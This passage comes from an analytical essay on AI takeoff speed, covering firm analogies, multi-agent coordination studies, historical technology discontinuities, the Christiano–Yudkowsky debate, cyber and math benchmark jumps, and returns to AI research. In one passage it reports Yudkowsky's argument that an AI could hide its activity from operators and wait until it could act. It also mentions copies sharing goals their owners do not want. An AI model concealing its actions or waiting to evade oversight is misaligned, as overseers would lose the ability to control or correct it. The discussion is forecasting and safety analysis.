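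Some of these gaps come from advantages that competitors cannot easily copy, such as a good location, and some may be errors in the data. An experiment with Indian textile firms is better evidence that management itself matters. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues arranged free advice from a consulting firm for a randomly chosen group of factories. The consultants taught ordinary practices such as recording defects, maintaining machines and tracking stock. Productivity rose 17% in the first year, compared with factories that did not get the full program.

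About nine years after the experiment began, the factories had dropped roughly half of the practices they had adopted. One common reason was that a manager had left. Many practices had spread to other factories in the same firm, but few had spread to other firms in the study. The advice was neither secret nor technically difficult, so copying can evidently fail even without those obstacles.

AI makes copying far easier, because a company can duplicate a trained model, with everything it has learned, by copying a file. In a 2025 essay about fully automated firms, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that people pay too much attention to how clever a single AI will be, and too little to what a company could do with workers it can copy. It could run many copies of its best engineer, each with skills that the engineer could never have written down. It could also copy a whole successful team, which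 human companies struggle to do when they open a new office.

Copying also avoids the delay of raising and educating new researchers. An AI company can double its research staff by doubling the computing power it uses to run it. If those researchers then found ways to run twice as many copies on the same chips, the company could double its staff again.

This difference defeats the inference from firms if the company can find enough computing power for the copies, but only weakens it otherwise. A company that has to buy new chips for every additional copy still depends on factories and power stations outside its control, so its workforce could grow much faster than a human one, but its growth would not necessarily accelerate. Useful work also has to keep up with the number of copies, which depends on how well the copies work together.

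### Employees have aims of their own

People who work for a company do not always want what is best for it. A manager may reject a profitable plan because it could get them into legal trouble personally. In Yudkowsky's more extreme example, a company might gain from assassinating a rival's chief executive, but the people who took the risk would receive only a small part of the benefit. Staff also hide mistakes, compete for promotion and misunderstand instructions.

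*Superintelligence 5* lists well-aligned goals among the possible advantages of duplicated digital minds. Copies of a model might have no careers to protect and no reason to hide information from one another. But this assumes that developers will train them that way. Two copies given different instructions could still work against each other, and copies that cooperate perfectly might share a goal their owners do not want.

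The disunity of firms matters less for takeoff speed than it seems. Suppose a company that could otherwise double its abilities every year loses half its effort to internal conflict. If its rate of improvement is proportional to effort, it will double its abilities every two years. The conflict slows growth but does not stop it. Internal conflict could explain why firms have not grown explosively only if it consumed a larger share of their effort as they got bigger.

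Firms may well lose more effort to poor cooperation as they grow, since larger companies tend to make less profit per employee. But firms with a few dozen committed staff have not grown explosively either. Better cooperation among AIs would therefore remove one source of waste, which would weaken the inference from firms to AI but not refute it.

### No organization is better than people at everything

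Muehlhauser's objection to Benthall about breadth rests on his definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many environments. He thought this ability was why humans, rather than chimpanzees, control the planet. By that standard, an organization must do more than outperform a typical person at one job, such as digging oil wells.

Benthall replies that only skills relevant to an organization's goals should count. This is a reasonable way to judge whether the organization does its job well, but it makes superintelligence too easy to achieve. A calculator is better than any person at everything its users want from it, and nobody thinks this makes it a superintelligence.

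A stronger reply is that an organization can obtain skills when it needs them. An oil company could hire a composer to write a symphony or a mathematician to prove a theorem. With enough money, a large company could reach a professional standard in more fields than any individual could master. But hiring does not raise the quality of its work in each field far above that of the best person available.

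Breadth also has little to do with whether an AI will undergo an intelligence explosion. A system that was excellent at AI research but terrible at music could still improve itself. Likewise, if firms were superhuman at every task needed to make better firms, their inability to write great novels would not explain why they haven't taken off. Muehlhauser's objection therefore refutes the claim that firms are superintelligent in his sense, but only slightly weakens the argument about speed.

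Breadth within research itself is the exception, because Jones's weak links apply to a research project as well as to an economy. A system that is superhuman at writing code but poor at choosing experiments may have to wait for people to choose them. Firms can hire experts for each of these jobs, but the experts still work at human speed.

### Teams of AI agents have coordination costs too

The advantage of copying would be smaller if large groups of AIs wasted as much effort as large groups of people. Researchers have begun to test this with AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks over many steps. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave teams of one to five agents sets of 20 small programming tasks. Some sets had 18 independent tasks, while others had 16 that depended on one another. The researchers assigned the tasks in advance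 so that the agents would not have to negotiate who did what.

The teams of AI agents were subject to the same limits as teams of people. They gained most on independent tasks and almost nothing on highly sequential ones, as Amdahl's law predicts. If 90% of the work can happen at the same time, five agents can be at most 3.6 times as fast as one. The observed speed-ups on these tasks were typically about 2.2 times. Overall, speed-ups fell significantly below the law's limits, except among teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6.

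Other results are worse for teams. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that teams did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent at planning tasks with sequential constraints, although some arrangements improved web navigation by about 9%. Once a single agent got more than 45% of a task right, adding others tended to make the results worse. That would be a problem for an AI company, which would want to copy its agents once they had become good.

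*Silo-Bench* (2026) measured the share of a single agent's performance that a team loses to coordination. Teams of two lost 15% to 49%, and on the harder tasks teams of 50 lost 80% to 100%. But the single agent had all the information from the start, while each team had to combine information held by different members. The test shows how badly agents can communicate. A company could avoid part of this loss by giving every copy the information it needed.

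More recent teams have done better. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 models on a benchmark of 200 programs. The agents could run each program and read its documentation but could not see its code, and they had to write a new version that behaved the same way. A lead agent could divide the work among others. Teams scored higher than an agent working alone, but they cost three to seven times as much and, in the main comparison, took 1.4 to 3.8 times as long.

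So the extra agents improved the quality of the work more than its speed. Having more agents explore the program before anyone wrote code kept improving the result as the team grew, but adding agents to write the code stopped helping after four, because they split it into more files that the lead then had to fit together. A lead that delegated only the planning did as well as one that delegated every stage, at half the cost.

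Frederick Brooks described the same problem in human software teams in *The Mythical Man-Month*, where he wrote that adding people to a late project makes it later. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) finds that the efficiency of AI teams does not rise in proportion to their size, and that a clear structure can limit communication overhead. Human organizations use managers and departments for much the same purpose.

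AI agents also make some of the same mistakes as human colleagues. *TeamBench* (2026), which tested 13 models in separate roles, found that teams rarely beat single agents on average. The agents that checked the work approved many submissions that should have failed, so AI teams, like the voters in Kasparov's game, can have trouble recognizing a good answer. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), more capable models often noticed a problem in the team but did not deal with it properly. Gemini 4 Argon scored highest, at 82.2, and frontier models most often failed by accepting a worse deal in a conflict.

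These findings support the defenders' reply that AI groups will lose productivity to coordination. We should not expect a thousand copies of a good researcher to do a thousand times as much on one problem. But they would lose much less if they could work on separate problems. A laboratory with a thousand promising experiments could give one to each copy and have them report only the results. The studies mostly measure how well agents share a single task, which is where extra copies help least.

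The teams in these studies also worked much like human ones. In Samway and colleagues' main experiments, each worker saw only its own part of the task, and workers could not talk to one another during the task. Patel expects automated firms to share information much more widely. He imagines copies that pool what they have learned, and a chief executive whose copies can follow everything that happens in the company. If this works, it would remove much of the difficulty of passing information through layers of management. Nobody has yet shown that it works, so current results are better evidence about the next few years than about how well AI organizations could eventually work.

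The speed objection would still hold even if coordination were very inefficient, because a single fast AI has no colleagues to wait for. In the 100-day project, which includes five days of waiting for an experiment, one AI that thought ten times as fast as a person would finish in 14.5 days working alone. People would need at least 20 days, no matter how many of them worked on it.

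## How often technologies jump ahead of their past trend

AI is a technology as well as a workforce, so forecasters can look at how often technologies have improved suddenly. In 1945, the first nuclear weapons released more than two thousand times as much energy per kilogram as any earlier explosive. If AI made a comparable jump near human level, one project could go from unimpressive to dominant with very little warning. A fast takeoff would probably need another cause, such as a feedback loop, if such jumps are rare.

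### How AI Impacts counted the jumps

The main attempt to count past jumps is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group kept expanding until 2020. The group looked for technologies that seemed to have improved suddenly and, according to the magazine Discover, offered $50 to $500 for strong examples. For each technology, it chose one or more measures, such as how much cotton one person could clean in a day, and collected historical data. The final set had 38 trends in about 21 areas.

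Each jump, or discontinuity, was measured by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. *Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020) gives suspension bridges as an example. Between 1826 and 1929 the record span grew from 176 to 564 meters, an average of 3.8 meters a year. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge beat the record by more than 500 meters, which would have taken over 130 years at the old rate.

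The researchers called a jump large if it was worth more than 100 years, and moderate if it was worth 10 to 100. They also judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to stand out, and called the jumps that did "robust". They found 88 jumps of at least ten years, caused by 63 events, but only ten events caused a jump that was both large and robust. Seven of them were:

| Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
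|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
| The steamship Great Eastern | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
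| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

The others were the George Washington Bridge, the second transatlantic telegraph and the Paris Gun, which fired German shells 25 miles into the air during the First World War.

Many famous inventions did not jump far ahead of the past trend. Penicillin did not put US syphilis deaths even ten years ahead of their trend. AlexNet, which made important progress in image recognition in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. The ratings of the best chess programs never jumped ten years ahead of trend between 1984 and 2018.

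### Thresholds, curves and measures

Some of the jumps came from steady progress that crossed a threshold. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains the jump in transatlantic speed this way. The Wright brothers' 1903 plane had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of a record-breaking liner in 1909. Planes got faster over the 16 years after 1903, but none could fly far enough to cross the ocean, so their speed didn't affect the transatlantic record. When a plane had the range, it crossed about four times as fast as the best liner.

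The threshold for missiles was even sharper, because a missile that coasts for most of its flight has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. The first one to do it was therefore bound to be far faster than any plane. Grace points out that someone who had watched rockets improve could have predicted this jump.

The size of a jump also depends on which curve the researchers extend. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of a steady exponential trend. But the size of British warships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. The choice of measure matters just as much. The first transatlantic telegraph was a two-thousand-year jump for short messages, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words.

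### What rate to apply to AI

About a third of the trends (12 of 38) had at least one large, robust jump. This share overstates how common jumps are, because the researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain them. They treat it as a rough upper limit, although they studied some trends only for short periods and may have missed jumps outside those periods.

On average, each trend had a 0.1% chance of a large, robust jump in any year, or about 1% per decade. In 2018, before the full count, AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* concluded that no argument its researchers had seen justified putting the chance of a jump around AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities) above the "extremely low base rate for all technologies". At that point, the researchers had verified only about five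 jumps of more than ten years' progress. After the full count, Grace thought jumps were more common than she had previously believed, "though still not that common".

For takeoff, the share of progress that came from jumps may be a better figure than their yearly rate. Large, robust jumps were rare, but they were big enough to account for 14% of all progress in the average trend. Takeoff is a particular stretch of progress, so 14% is closer than the yearly rate to the chance that a jump would cover a given part of it. A forecaster who started at 14% would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 6 to reach even odds, compared with 99 for one who started at 1%. Both starting points are probably too high because of how the researchers chose the trends.

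At the same rate, researchers who tracked a thousand AI benchmarks should expect about one large jump a year, if the benchmarks behaved like the measures in the study. A jump in one benchmark would therefore be weak evidence about the others. Takeoff could also be fast without any jump, because an ability that doubled every month would follow a smooth curve.

### Christiano's case for continuity

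*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argues that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, because that is easier. The slightly worse AI would already transform the world, so Christiano expects world output to double over four years before it first doubles in a single year.

His argument relies on competition. If a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, someone could have raised half as much six months earlier, trained a weaker AI, and made enormous profits. Investors would be unlikely to pass up that opportunity. He applies the same reasoning to self-improvement and expects an AI that is mediocre at improving AI to come before one that is great at it.

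AI Impacts gives a related reason to expect fewer jumps in what people value than in technical measures. Suppose guns became a hundred times as useful once their bullets passed 500 meters a second. Manufacturers would be willing to spend nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed might then jump, but usefulness per dollar would not. Nuclear weapons may be a real example, since it isn't clear that they were a cheaper way to get the same explosive power.

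The historical count partly supports this. The study's 16 measures of product features, such as ship size, averaged 4.6 jumps each, counting the less robust ones, while the other 22 measures averaged 0.7. But people cared a lot about crossing the Atlantic quickly, and three measures of transatlantic speed accounted for four of the ten large, robust jumps. Progress on valuable things can jump when few people are working on them. Cyrus Field seems to have led all five attempts to lay the transatlantic telegraph cable, and Grace suspects that his persistence may have brought it forward by years.

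Human evolution is a common counterexample to smooth progress, because chimpanzees have brains broadly like ours but have never built anything like our technology. Christiano replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for their ability to invent things. AI developers try to make their systems useful, so he expects usefulness to rise more smoothly.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about the essay in September 2021. Yudkowsky agreed that every breakthrough has precursors, but thought this fact was almost never helpful. An hour before the Chicago pile sustained a chain reaction, there was a pile that almost could. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their successful plane, but not ones that flew at a fifth of the speed. He argued that "the real world is allowed to do discontinuous things to you anyways", even if someone looking back can always find a quantity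 that changed smoothly.

He mainly argued that a small change in a cause can have a very large effect. The Chicago pile, for example, would have behaved completely differently at 0.999 new neutrons per neutron than at 1.001. Similarly, an AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing from its operators would have good reason to wait, while one that could hide everything could act. So even if an AI's ability to hide improved gradually, its behavior would change all at once.

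He also thought Christiano had dismissed the evidence from human evolution too easily. Whatever evolution was selecting for, a fairly small change to an ape's brain produced minds that could learn nuclear physics as well as toolmaking. This suggests that some small design changes can produce many abilities at once, and AI developers might find such a change.

Finally, Yudkowsky doubted that competition would lead developers to explore every promising approach. The Wright brothers' project was a tiny part of spending on transport, and a decisive AI might similarly come from a neglected part of a huge industry. He saw AlphaGo as a recent break in the trend. Christiano answered that progress in Go sped up because a large laboratory had entered a field of small projects, and that even this jump put Go only a few years ahead of its trend. He argued that nobody could repeat it in an industry that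 had already invested trillions.

Christiano complained that Yudkowsky kept claiming past surprises as victories without saying in advance what he expected. They considered a bet on Codex, OpenAI's coding model. Christiano suggested that its income might quickly reach some level below $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky would have bet on jumpier growth, but they never agreed on terms.

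AI revenue has since grown much faster than Christiano suggested. Anthropic's, for example, grew twelvefold in a year. But that growth came over many months and alongside enormous investment, and the strongest models came from the best-funded companies rather than an overlooked group. So far this evidence fits Christiano's account better, although Yudkowsky was mainly talking about the final steps before a takeoff, which these figures do not cover.

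### Recent AI progress

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes one of the steadiest measures of AI progress. It estimates the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's time, at which a model fails half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Mozilla more recently estimated a doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models, which is faster but not a sudden break from the trend.

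This series could hardly ever jump by AI Impacts' definition. Ten years of progress at the recent rate is about 22 doublings, so a single model would have to handle tasks nearly four million times as long as its predecessor could. A model that went from one-hour tasks to 16-hour tasks would be less than two years ahead of trend, though its users would find it drastically better. A threshold in years suits slow trends such as bridge spans, but it can miss important changes in a fast-moving field.

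AI progress in mathematics looks much more sudden. When asked in Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time* how hard a problem AI could solve, the mathematician Daniel Litt called a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, "a pretty good baseline". On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes as both simple to explain and deep.

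Johnson (2026), in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, reports that in June four AI systems together gave passing answers to seven of the ten problems in First Proof, a test graded by 30 mathematicians. By August, OpenAI had solved ten problems on which the main result had not advanced for at least a decade, for under $2,000 each. Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, notes that the company did not say how many other problems it had paid to attempt without success.

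*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, LessWrong, December 2026) avoids that problem by using a fixed list. Of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months. The earlier record was four in a year, and fewer than 32 in total were resolved in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025. At the average rate for those 34 years, mathematics made more than 34 years of progress in half a year, which puts it at least 33 years ahead of its trend. That is at least a moderate jump by AI Impacts' definition.

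The count of solved problems may have jumped more than the models' underlying ability. Solving an open problem is a threshold measure, like transatlantic flight. A model that can nearly prove a theorem adds nothing to the total, and many problems may be solved at around the same time once models become good enough. Companies also began spending heavily on these problems, which may explain some of the jump, as Christiano thought it did in Go.

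### One new model, several sizes of jump

How far a technology appears to jump ahead of its past trend depends on the measure, and tests of hacking ability show this most clearly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated computer networks in which a model must complete a long chain of steps to succeed. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called Anthropic's model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

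In December, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest network in every completed run, which the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never done. A well-defended company would be harder for the models to break into, because this network had no active defenders and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

The security company Irregular compared two of the same models on other tests. The table shows its figures, from *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, next to the institute's result.

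| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's hardest network | 0% | 100% of completed runs |
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

The success rate roughly doubled on most of the tests between the top row and the elite row. Someone who saw only one of those two rows would conclude either that AI had suddenly learned to hack (from the top row) or that nothing had changed (from the elite row).

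Steady improvement can produce such different results. Suppose an attack takes 30 steps, a single mistake ruins it, and each new model makes half as many mistakes per step as the last.

| Model | Chance of a mistake at each step | Longest task it completes half the time | Chance of completing all 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 3 steps | 0.1% |
| 2 | 10% | 7 steps | 4% |
| 3 | 5% | 14 steps | 21% |
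| 4 | 2.5% | 27 steps | 47% |
| 5 | 1.25% | 55 steps | 69% |
| 6 | 0.6% | 111 steps | 83% |

The task length in the third column, which is similar to METR's measure, doubles with every model. The last column goes from almost nothing to about half in three models. The numbers are only illustrative, because real agents can often recover from mistakes, but progress across the same models can look smooth on one measure and sudden on another. Averages over many tests also tend to be smooth, because models pass different thresholds at different times, so a smooth average does not rule out a jump in one dangerous ability.

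### Which measure matters for takeoff

Freedom to choose the time window and the measure makes it easy to explain away any jump, or to find jumps everywhere. A commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* objected to people who deliberately make these choices to fit their story. Forecasters can guard against this by choosing the measure before they see the results, based on what they want to know.

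People who want to know how much warning they will get should look at specific dangerous abilities, even though these measures are the most likely to jump. For example, knowing that an AI's error rate fell smoothly doesn't help a company whose network that AI has broken into. Scott Alexander explains in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that a sudden takeoff would require safety methods to be ready beforehand, without any trial and error.

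Whether takeoff will be local depends on the gap between the leading project and the next one, so a jump that several companies make at about the same time is not evidence for a local takeoff. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model, after Mythos Preview, to complete one of the institute's full attack simulations. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports the institute's view that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models.

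The most useful measure for takeoff speed is how much AI speeds up AI research. In the 2021 discussion, Christiano described a point at which AI makes the whole field move twice as fast, after which the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. Test scores matter only if they help predict that speed-up. A model that can prove famous theorems may barely help a laboratory that spends most of its time waiting for experiments. The laboratory could speed up abruptly, though, if a model took over the last step that needed people, even if test scores had risen smoothly for years. Christiano expects people to be contributing so little by then that removing them would make little difference.

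## Whether better AI researchers keep making AI research faster

If AI doubles the speed of AI research, the resulting AI may soon double it again. But the second doubling could take longer, because researchers find the easiest improvements first. Which happens depends largely on the returns to research effort, usually written r. A technology's r is the number of times its efficiency doubles when the total effort put into researching it doubles once. Automated research speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

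### The threshold

Suppose a laboratory has a fixed number of chips and AI does all its research. When its software becomes twice as efficient, it can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. By the definition of r, total research effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) for efficiency to double once. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, but twice as many researchers are doing the work. So:

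time for a doubling ÷ time for the previous doubling = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

If r = 2, each doubling takes 1.41 times as much work as the last, so twice as many researchers finish it in 71% of the time. If r = 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much work as the last, so twice as many researchers take twice as long.

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |
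| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |

In the top row, infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months. This is hyperbolic growth with B = 1 − 1/r = 0.5, which is close to Roodman's estimate for world output. Real software can't become infinitely efficient, so r would eventually have to fall below 1.

The threshold matters less if the laboratory keeps buying chips. When r is below 1, efficiency eventually doubles r/(1 − r) times for every doubling of the chip supply, which is once if r = 0.5 and four times if r = 0.8. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, estimates that the computing power available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, if r = 0.8, efficiency would eventually grow 39-fold a year (2.5^4), although the loop could not sustain itself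 without new chips.

### Ideas are getting harder to find

Human research has become less productive in many fields, as Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found in 2020. Their best-known example is Moore's law. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, cites their finding that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, meaning the industry needed 18 times as much research effort to keep chips improving at the same rate. Productivity in drug research fell even further. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s.

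The chip figures don't rule out acceleration, because they imply an r well above 1. If transistor counts doubled every two years, they doubled 21.5 times between 1971 and 2014. Research effort rose eighteenfold, or about 4.2 doublings. Each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of the transistor count, so r was about 5. Each doubling of the transistor count took about 14% more work than the one before. If every doubling had also doubled the number of researchers, each would have taken about 57% as long as the one before.

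Chip companies such as Intel never had that loop, because better chips did not give them twice as many engineers. They also needed much more equipment, which AI researchers would not supply directly. So although an r of 5 shows that falling productivity is compatible with acceleration, chip design might not have exploded even with AI engineers.

The US economy as a whole looks less favorable. The additive model of productivity, in which a fixed number of researchers adds a fixed amount each year, corresponds to r = 1. Since research effort has grown greatly without increasing the yearly gain, r is probably below 1. Returns evidently differ between fields, so r for AI has to be estimated from evidence about AI research itself.

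### Thorstad's case against an explosion

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, is willing to assume that AI will approach human intelligence, but he doubts that its intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it far exceeded ours. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks a claim like this has a low prior probability and that its defenders have not supplied the strong evidence it needs.

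Falling research productivity is one of his reasons. He also argues that a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process, and that physical limits will slow it down, since the best transistors are already only about ten times the diameter of an atom. Finally, he argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and modeling oil reservoirs, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

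A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy uses chess to make the same point. Chess programs' ratings rose in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, even though computing power and algorithms both improved exponentially. If designing AI is similar, the post argues, machine intelligence would grow only slightly faster than linearly.

However, whether progress in chess looks linear depends on the scale. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should win 64% of the time, or odds of 16 to 9. Each further 100 points multiplies the odds by the same factor, so when a rating rises linearly, the odds grow exponentially. Neither scale measures how much more research a better AI could do. The threshold calculation also does not require any AI to become more intelligent, because more efficient software lets a laboratory run more copies of the same AI.

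Thorstad is more persuasive when he examines specific defenses of the explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He supported this by comparing Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who would not have. Thorstad replies that a single example from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, cannot show that the relationship holds through many rounds of improvement. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than him but unable to design a computer.

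Thorstad makes a similar objection to Bostrom's claim that the first computer emulation of a human brain would be easy to improve. He agrees that early improvements might come quickly, but he sees no reason to expect enough of them to produce superintelligence.

Thorstad also argues that even a small decline in research productivity becomes large when it compounds over many rounds. That is true, but the AI workforce compounds too, and the chip figures he cites suggest that it could do so much faster. He argues more convincingly that a high r today may not last. If r stayed above 1 for only three doublings, AI would become eight times as efficient, which is far short of the growth Bostrom describes.

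### Yudkowsky's reading of the same history

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky treats the size of these returns as the central open question. In the extreme skeptical case he describes, performance rises only with the logarithm of the work put in. With a base-10 logarithm, a million units of work would bring a gain of 6. Reinvesting those 6 units would bring the total work to 1,000,006, which would hardly increase the gain. Millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would likewise achieve only a little more than one copy.

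Yudkowsky thinks human evolution is evidence against returns this low. If each step up in intelligence had been ten times as hard as the last, *Homo sapiens* should have taken ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* took to evolve from *Australopithecus*, but it did not. He admits that this is a great simplification, and a step's difficulty for evolution may differ from its difficulty for engineers.

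Thorstad takes falling research productivity as a warning that better AI researchers may not keep making AI research faster. Yudkowsky thinks the record probably understates what AI could do, because people could not use their discoveries to improve their own brains. The chip figures fit both views, since ideas became harder to find, but slowly enough that a growing AI workforce could compensate.

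Yudkowsky also expects an AI to look for ways around obstacles. Unlike a pile of uranium, which can't respond to a rod that absorbs its neutrons, an AI short of computing power could look for experiments that need less of it. This is a reason not to treat every current bottleneck as permanent, though it doesn't show that there is a way around each one.

### Estimates for AI software

Forethought's researchers have made the most detailed attempts to apply the threshold to AI. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) concluded from past improvements in algorithms that the feedback could outweigh diminishing returns. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the chance of an accelerating software loop at roughly even.

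In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) used a range for r of 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. At 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes 89% as long as the last. At 0.4 it takes nearly three times as long, and at 3.6 about 60% as long. They estimated about a 60% chance that full automation of AI research would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years of progress into less than one.

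Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how automation could affect the economy, uses a related quantity, λ, which measures how much faster research goes when more people work on it at the same time. For the chess program Stockfish, which had by far the best data, λ was about 0.4 for human labor. At that value, doubling the number of researchers would speed up progress by only 32%, partly because they duplicate one another's work. GATE's central value for spending on AI software is even lower, at 0.14, so doubling the budget speeds up progress by about 10%. The upper end of its range is 1, at which doubling the budget would double the speed.

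AI could still be above the threshold despite these low values of λ, because r also depends on β, which measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. In the standard model, r is λ divided by β, so if λ is 0.4, r is 2 when β is 0.2 and 0.5 when β is 0.8.

The data leave room for large errors. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that existing estimates come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, so researchers may have credited better software with gains that came from more chips. Suppose software efficiency appears to have doubled ten times while research effort doubled eight times, for an r of 1.25. If three of those ten doublings came from more computing power, r is 0.88, which is below the threshold instead of above it.

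Most estimates also measure how much compute a laboratory needs to train a model of a given ability. But the number of AI systems it can use as researchers depends on how much compute each one takes to run, and nobody knows whether the returns to research are similar for training and running models.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes greater efficiency, which provides more AI labor for tasks AI can already do, from greater capability, which reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. Research tasks are complements, so the tasks AI can't do limit overall progress, as in Jones's weak-links argument. An r above 1 is therefore not enough to keep AI research accelerating until AI can do nearly all of it.

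### Computing power for experiments

The threshold calculation also assumes that research needs only researchers. AI researchers test their ideas by training models, and many of these tests need many chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates the computing power used for experiments from that used to run AI researchers and train the final models. A shortage of computing power for any of these uses could hold back progress.

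*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily laboratories can substitute researchers for computing power. In the baseline model the two are strong substitutes, so many AI researchers could make up for a lack of chips. An alternative model accounts for the growing amount of computing power needed for experiments on near-frontier models. There, the elasticity of substitution is close to zero, so extra researchers achieve little without more computing power.

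The two results come from different assumptions about what counts as an experiment. If a laboratory gets 100 times as much computing power, it can run 100 times as many experiments of the old size. But if a useful experiment now needs 100 times as much power, the laboratory can run only as many as before. The central question is therefore how much researchers can learn from small models, and the available data are not enough to answer it.

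Eth and Davidson think there are ways around the problem. Better algorithms have historically reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs, so the same chips could support more of them. AI researchers might also learn to predict a large model's behavior from a small one. But a laboratory may use the freed computing power to train larger models, and small tests can miss problems that appear only at full scale.

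Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. He reported that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that outside estimates of its training compute had typically been too high.

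This makes a takeoff driven by software more plausible, because large gains did not require ever larger training runs. But discovering those gains may still have required a lot of computing power, since a company could use far more on experiments than on a modest final training run. Kaplan himself called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

### Measured speed-ups inside AI companies

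Direct measurements could eventually settle more than historical estimates can. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day into the company's software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because the measure doesn't account for quality.

Bottlenecks make the figure harder to interpret. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time coding and half on other work, and each piece of code still required as much other work as before. Even if AI made coding instantaneous, they could produce only twice as much code. An eightfold increase means either that AI sped up the other work too, or that much of the extra code needed less thought. Thomas Kwa of METR modeled what the increase implies about researchers' productivity, but some of his colleagues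 disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion.

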